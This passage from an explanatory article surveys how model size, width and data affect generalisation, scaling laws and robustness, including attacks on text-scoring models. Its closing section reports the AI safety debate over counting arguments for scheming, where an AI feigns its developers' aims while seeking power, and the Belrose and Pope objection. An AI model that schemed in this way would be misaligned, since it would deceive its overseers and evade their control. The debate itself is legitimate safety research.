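They also tested whether an outsider could tell training text from unseen text by its lower loss. Their formula predicts how the success of this attack falls as data grow relative to capacity. For models of 124 million and 1.56 billion parameters, they chose datasets with predicted attack scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. The measured scores were 0.96 to 0.98, 0.66 to 0.71, and 0.53 to 0.55, respectively. The formula implies that the attack fails on the average passage at 100 or more training tokens per parameter.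 Morris and colleagues place all contemporary models in that range, although Llama 3.1 405B has only 39 tokens per parameter.

### Scaling laws and the best size for a budget

Scaling laws are formulas fitted to the test loss of many models of different sizes. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that with plenty of data, the loss falls roughly as p^(−0.076), where p is the number of parameters, so ten times the parameters lowers the loss by about 16%. They concluded that most of any increase in computing power should go into larger models.

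In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat the four times larger Gopher with a similar amount of computation. In 2024 Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues showed in *Chinchilla Scaling* that one of DeepMind's published formulas fitted its own data poorly, and re-estimated it as

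loss = 1.82 + 482/p^0.348 + 2,085/N^0.366.

The loss is in nats, where 1 nat is 1.44 bits. The constant 1.82 is the part that no model can remove. The next term is the cost of a limited model and the last is the cost of limited text. Training takes about 6pN arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget a larger model has to read less text. The table gives the loss above 1.82 in both situations:

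| Parameters | Loss with 1.4 trillion tokens | Tokens at Chinchilla's compute | Loss at Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.257 | 14 trillion | 0.214 |
| 70 billion | 0.157 | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 |
| 700 billion | 0.112 | 0.14 trillion | 0.211 |

A model ten times the size of Chinchilla is better if it is trained on the same text, but training it takes ten times the compute. With the same compute it is worse, because it can be trained on only a tenth as much text. The optimal size in a scaling law is therefore the best size for a given amount of compute, and it does not imply that a larger model would overfit. Many developers deliberately train models smaller than this optimum because they are cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on 1,875 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

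Like the bound of Yu and colleagues, the formula has one term for model size and another for data, but it describes the typical result of one training recipe rather than every minimiser. It has no term that grows with p, so it always predicts a lower loss for a larger model trained on the same text, and it could not show a double descent peak even if one existed. DeepMind fitted the formula to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, so the predictions for the two larger sizes in the table are extrapolations.

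### Changing only the width

Scaling laws relate a model's loss to its number of parameters, and developers usually make models deeper and wider at the same time. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that models with the same number of parameters had nearly the same loss across a wide range of widths and depths, which suggests that width helps mostly by adding parameters.

The capacity measurements of Morris and colleagues do isolate width. Eight-layer models with vectors of length 32, 64, 128 and 256 had capacities of 0.49, 1.7, 6.5 and 25 million bits. Each doubling of width multiplied both the parameter count and the capacity by three to four. In one-layer models, storage per parameter fell from 3.9 to 2.9 bits over the same widths, so width alone had diminishing returns in the shallowest models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* tested six widths and also found that capacity grew almost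 linearly with the parameter count. These experiments measure how well a model stores random strings, which is a different ability from predicting new text.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, proposes a reason for width itself to matter. It assumes that a model represents many more features than its vectors have coordinates, so the directions for different features must overlap. At width W, the squared overlap between random directions is about 1/W, and in their theory the loss falls at the same rate. They found roughly this relation in several families of open models, but the wider models in those families are also deeper, so the agreement does not isolate the effect of width.

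The Transformers that Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues widened without adding layers did show a peak in test error, but on small translation datasets.

### A theory of width and data together

Girardin, Troiani and colleagues (2026), in *How Width and Data Shape Generalization Scaling Laws in Quadratic Neural Networks*, calculate how test error depends on width and data in a network that learns its features. It has one hidden layer with a squared activation:

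f(x) = (1/√W) · Σ [ (w_j·x/√d)² − ‖w_j‖²/d ], summed over the W neurons.

A network of width W that outputs a sum of W squares can respond to at most W independent directions in the input. The target function has the same form, with the strength of its i-th direction proportional to i^(−γ), and the labels contain random noise. The analysis covers the global minimiser of the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights.

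With a weak penalty, four things can happen as the network widens. The table shows them for d = 400, γ = 1.25 and N = 40,000, using their formulas without the constants, so the errors show only rough proportions:

| Width | Error grows or shrinks as | Error at the end of the range | Effect of extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | W^(−(2γ−1)) | 0.06 | They capture the next strongest directions |
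| 6 to 100 | dW/N | 1 | They fit noise |
| 100 to about 170 | N/(dW) | 0.57 | They spread the fitted noise more thinly |
| above 170 | constant | 0.57 | None |

The number of parameters is p = dW, so the error rises as p/N, peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, and then falls as N/p. This is a double descent curve, but the second descent ends far above the lowest point of the first. The best network has a width of about 6 and about 16 training examples per parameter. A model can therefore overfit noise long before it can interpolate the training data, and having fewer parameters than examples does not by itself prevent overfitting.

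Two changes remove the problem. The first is to use the best penalty, which must shrink as 1/√W as the network widens. The error then falls until the width is about 6 and stays flat after that, at a rate that no method can beat. The second is to use enough data, with N well above d^(1+2γ), which is d^3.5 here. The noisy middle range then disappears, and the error falls with width up to W = d.

Girardin and colleagues find that limiting the width, tuning the penalty and cutting a wide network back after training can each reach the best possible rate. So a guarantee that wider is better would need a condition on the penalty or the amount of data, even for global minimisers.

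Their formulas come from a heuristic method in statistical physics and have not been proved. For W below d the training problem is non-convex, yet gradient-based training at d = 400 reached errors very close to the predicted ones, even with a single neuron. They do not expect the exact exponents to carry over to deep networks, but they expect a similar analysis to work for attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that determine which earlier tokens matter for the next one, because these also combine inputs in pairs. Language models also differ in that they are trained in one pass and never reach the minimiser that the theory describes.

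### The position in late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor for a very large body of text, and argues that its loss is the best way to track progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss on a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the data to confirm that better pretraining still helps. But the data only show how loss changed over time, so they cannot separate the effect of larger models from that of more text or better methods.

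Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. He led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If all 10²⁶ operations went into pretraining, the formula above would recommend about a trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, and a much wider model would do worse. Better algorithms change the formula's constants, so its recommendation may already be out of date.

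Capabilities can also improve with almost no change in pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) uses Kaplan's data to report that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

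The effects of algorithms and size are hard to separate, however. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help more as training runs grow. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that measured the gain only at the larger scale would credit the algorithm alone with an improvement that also required the extra compute.

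## Does accuracy gained from width carry over to rare groups, altered inputs and new settings?

Every guarantee so far concerns average accuracy on inputs from the same distribution as the training data. A network can meet such a guarantee and still fail on a small group of inputs, on slightly altered inputs, or in a setting where patterns from the training data no longer hold. Extra width improves average accuracy more reliably than it improves accuracy in these cases.

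### Rare groups

If a group makes up a share π of the data and the average error is at most ε, the error on that group can be as high as ε/π. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, blond men make up about 0.85% of the training images. A classifier that gets every blond man wrong and everyone else right is about 99.15% accurate. To guarantee an error of at most 10% on blond men, the theorem of Yu and colleagues would have to guarantee an average error of at most about 0.085%. The number of examples the theorem requires grows as 1/ε², so this would take about 14,000 times as much data as guaranteeing an average error of 10%.

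Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested how larger models affect such groups. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without determining it. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, which is much more common among women in the dataset. In Waterbirds, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. The label and the correlated feature (gender in CelebA, background in Waterbirds) divide each dataset into four groups. Sagawa and colleagues reweighted the loss so that all four groups counted equally, and measured the error on the group where it was highest. They varied the width of a ResNet10 from 1 to 96 for CelebA, and trained output weights on 1 to 10,000 random features for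 Waterbirds.

| Dataset | Best small model | Its worst-group test error | Worst-group test error of large models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | width 1 | 25.6% | above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets. The large models fitted every blond man and every waterbird on land in the training set, but did worst on new examples from these groups. The small models had an advantage only with reweighting, because without it the worst-group error was high at every size.

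Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how many examples a model has to memorise. In their synthetic version, 100 noisy "core" coordinates carry the label, 100 much less noisy coordinates carry the cue, and the cue matches the label in 90% of 3,000 examples. By a rough count, a classifier that averages the core coordinates gets 476 examples (about 16%) wrong, while one that averages the cue coordinates gets only the 300 examples where the cue and label disagree wrong. A small model cannot memorise those 300, and reweighting increases their share of the loss, so it learns the core coordinates. A large model can memorise either set of mistakes, but memorising the 300 takes smaller weights, so it uses the cue. When Sagawa and colleagues made the groups equal in size, so that following the cue would leave 1,500 mistakes, larger models also did better on the worst group.

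They prove a version of this for a linear classifier with one core feature, one cue and many weak noise features. As in benign overfitting, the noise features let the model memorise individual points, and each memorised point adds a roughly fixed amount to the squared length of the weights, which the maximum-margin classifier minimises. Using the cue therefore adds an amount proportional to the number of exceptions, while using the core feature adds an amount proportional to N. If at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and the cue is clean enough, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least 2/3, which is worse than guessing. Without the noise features, the reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below 1/4.

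Reweighting fails in large models because of implicit bias. Multiplying an example's cross-entropy loss by 100 has the same effect as lowering its margin by about ln 100 = 4.6. Once a model classifies every training example correctly and its margins keep growing, a fixed shift of 4.6 stops mattering, so the model approaches the same maximum-margin classifier with or without the weights. Removing examples does change that classifier. When Sagawa and colleagues reduced every group to the size of the smallest, keeping 3.4% of CelebA, larger models improved on the worst group too. Their best large model had a worst-group error of 15.1%, with about the same average error as the width-1 network trained on all the data.

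Later work found that the harm depends heavily on the training recipe. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained image and text models with ordinary ERM, without reweighting. Larger models were never clearly worse on the worst group, and larger pretrained models were better on two of the datasets. This is compatible with the earlier result, since small models have no advantage over larger ones without reweighting. In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) study random-feature models in which the minority follows a different function from the majority, and prove that over-parameterisation always helps the minority in that setting.

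LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters to convergence. With a suitable class-balancing method, larger models improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12% when they interpolated the training set and by up to 40% when they did not. With an unsuitable method or no balancing, larger models did no better or did worse. Repeating examples from the rarer class was sometimes unsuitable, probably because the models overfitted the few repeated examples.

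Relying on a spurious feature can even lower average error. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on such a feature and its test loss on the training distribution. A guarantee of low average loss therefore does not imply that the model ignores the feature.

### Altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Robust accuracy at radius r is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly even after the worst change of length at most r. Yu and colleagues prove that a minimiser of the training loss can be accurate and still have limited robust accuracy. Their result needs two conditions:

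- some network of width W0 has a margin of at least c₀ on every training example;
- one can move each training input by at most r so that, on the original and moved inputs together, no network of width W0 has an average margin above c₁.

If c₁ is well below c₀/2, every minimiser wider than W0 is fragile. A minimiser of width W has an average margin of at least about kc₀ on the training set, where k = W/W0, because it must do at least as well as the earlier stack of about k copies. Any network of width W is also a sum of about k networks of width W0, so its average margin over the original and moved inputs together is at most about kc₁. The minimiser's average margin over the moved inputs is therefore at most about k(2c₁ − c₀), which is negative, so it must get some of them wrong.

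The theorem guarantees only a tiny share of fragile inputs. A ReLU network of width W within the weight limits cannot have an output much larger than dW, so this share is at least of order (c₀ − 2c₁)/(d·W0), less some corrections. With d = 784, W0 = 10, c₀ = 1 and c₁ = 0, that is about 0.013%. Even ignoring constants, the correction for random sampling exceeds this figure until N reaches roughly 590 million. The theorem shows that accuracy does not imply robustness, but such a small share does not explain why attacks on real networks succeed so often. The result also holds for wide networks, because the proven share of fragile inputs does not shrink as W grows.

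A different result makes size a requirement for robustness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. They prove that any model with p parameters that fits N noisy labels more closely than the noise level must have

L of at least order √(Nd/p),

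apart from logarithms and a factor for how far the fit goes below the noise. Fitting the labels at all takes about N parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about N·d. At the size of MNIST, that is 47 million parameters instead of 60,000.

The proof first bounds the probability that a single smooth function fits the labels. On high-dimensional data such as points on a sphere, a smooth function is close to its average almost everywhere. It therefore cannot often be near +1 and also often near −1, so one of the two must have probability at most about e^(−d/L²). If the labels are random signs, roughly half of each kind, the function fits all N of them with probability at most about e^(−Nd/L²). A class with p bounded parameters behaves like a list of about e^p functions, up to logarithms in the exponent, so we can expect one of them to fit only if p is at least about Nd/L². This bound is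 nearly the best possible because a sum of smooth bumps, one around each training input, fits any labels with N(d + 1) parameters.

The law needs noisy labels, parameters of limited size and data on which smooth functions concentrate in this way. Two results from 2026 relax these conditions:

- Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, removes the limit on the weights for two-layer ReLU networks, where a smooth fit takes about one neuron per example, up to a logarithm. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that the law fails without that limit at three layers.
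- Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, allows data with heavier tails. The bound is the same until the parameters far outnumber the examples. Beyond that it weakens to order √d·N/p, so it requires only about N√d parameters for a smooth fit, or 1.7 million at the size of MNIST.

Bubeck and Sellke also compare the law with real data, in a discussion they call highly speculative. They guess that MNIST has an effective dimension between 15 and 150, in which case the law would require one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments with networks trained to resist attacks, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust networks of the time had.

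Having enough parameters does not make a model robust. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues that random-feature models stay fragile at every size, while certain kernel models become robust once the parameter count p reaches about N·d. A wide network can have as many parameters as the law requires and still be one of the fragile minimisers that Yu and colleagues describe.

Larger networks do resist attacks better when they are trained on attacked images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on synthetic CIFAR10 images. They used adversarial training, which changes each training image to raise the loss before the network learns from it. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. Their best model classified 74%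 of attacked images correctly, three percentage points above the previous record, while the best networks classify nearly 100% of unaltered images correctly. From fitted formulas, they predict that accuracy on attacked images will level off near 90%, partly because about a tenth of these images no longer look like their original class, even to people. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations.

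For language models, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that greater size does not reliably improve robustness without safety training, though adversarial training works better on larger models. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three models that score the quality of text, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and attacks that insert a sentence worked better as the models got larger. None of the models appears to have had adversarial training.

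### New settings

Many functions agree on the training distribution and differ elsewhere. Suppose each training input has two features, x₁ = y and x₂ = 3y, where y = ±1 is the label. The linear classifier with the largest margin has weights proportional to (1, 3), and it is always right on this distribution. In a new setting where x₂ = −3y, its margin is proportional to 1 − 9 = −8, and it is always wrong. A classifier that used only x₁ would be right in both settings. Because both classifiers are always right in the first setting, neither more data from that setting nor more width can show which one is better in the new setting.

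Evidence from large models fits this picture. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images to text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. None had any training specific to the test tasks. Besides CelebA, they used UrbanCars, in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars while both the background and a nearby object may point to the wrong answer. The table gives rank correlations across all the models, and the average change in 26 comparisons where the image network grew but the training data and other settings stayed the same:

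| Test | Correlation with model size | Correlation with amount of training data | Average change with size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.68 | 0.59 | +2.6 points |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.48 | 0.57 | −0.6 points |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 0.05 | 0.41 | −4.2 points |

The larger model did better in 25 of 26 comparisons on ImageNet but in only 12 of 25 on UrbanCars, where there were large differences in both directions. This is better evidence that size has no reliable effect on UrbanCars than that it does harm. The choice of training data mattered more. Models trained on a carefully filtered dataset of roughly two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, although those averages cover different architectures. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found that newer systems are also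 affected by misleading cues. It tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 patterns of such cues, and even state-of-the-art models frequently relied on them.

Size helps more when the images look different but the cues still point to the right answer. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on images with noise, blur, geometric masks, pasted objects and changes of artistic style. It measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify an image it had got right. This rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters and by about 3 points for every tenfold increase in training images. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these two figures partly measure the same effect. Data quality mattered too. Alterations misled the most robust model, DINOv2-G,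 10.3% of the time, and two models trained on about 155 times as many images did slightly worse.

### The dispute over counting arguments

A debate in AI safety also concerns functions that agree in training and differ elsewhere. Some researchers worry that a trained AI could be a schemer, which pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power for other ends. In a 2023 report, the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith discusses a counting argument for this, that there are more possible schemers because they could have a wide variety of goals, while a model that is not scheming must have benign ones. The post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of the argument, which is that an X is much more likely than a Y if a space contains many more Xs than Ys and there is no strong reason to expect a Y.

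Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning predicts severe overfitting, because far more functions fit a training set but fail on new data than do well on both. Yet large networks usually generalise. Belrose and Pope conclude that such counts don't show what training will produce, and that nothing justifies treating all goals as equally likely.

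Some of their critics agree that equal probabilities are a poor model of training. Others answer that networks avoid overfitting because researchers spent years finding methods that prevent it, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming.

The research on random weights supports part of the objection. Random networks that happen to fit a few images classify new ones better than chance, even without an optimiser. Counting functions gives the wrong prediction here, and counting weight settings gives a better one. But researchers detect overfitting with held-out data from the training distribution, and a schemer would by definition do well on that data. Good generalisation is evidence that training strongly favours some functions over others, which weakens any argument from a bare count. It doesn't show that training favours the right function among those that agree in training. On CelebA,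 large networks learned one that failed for blond men.
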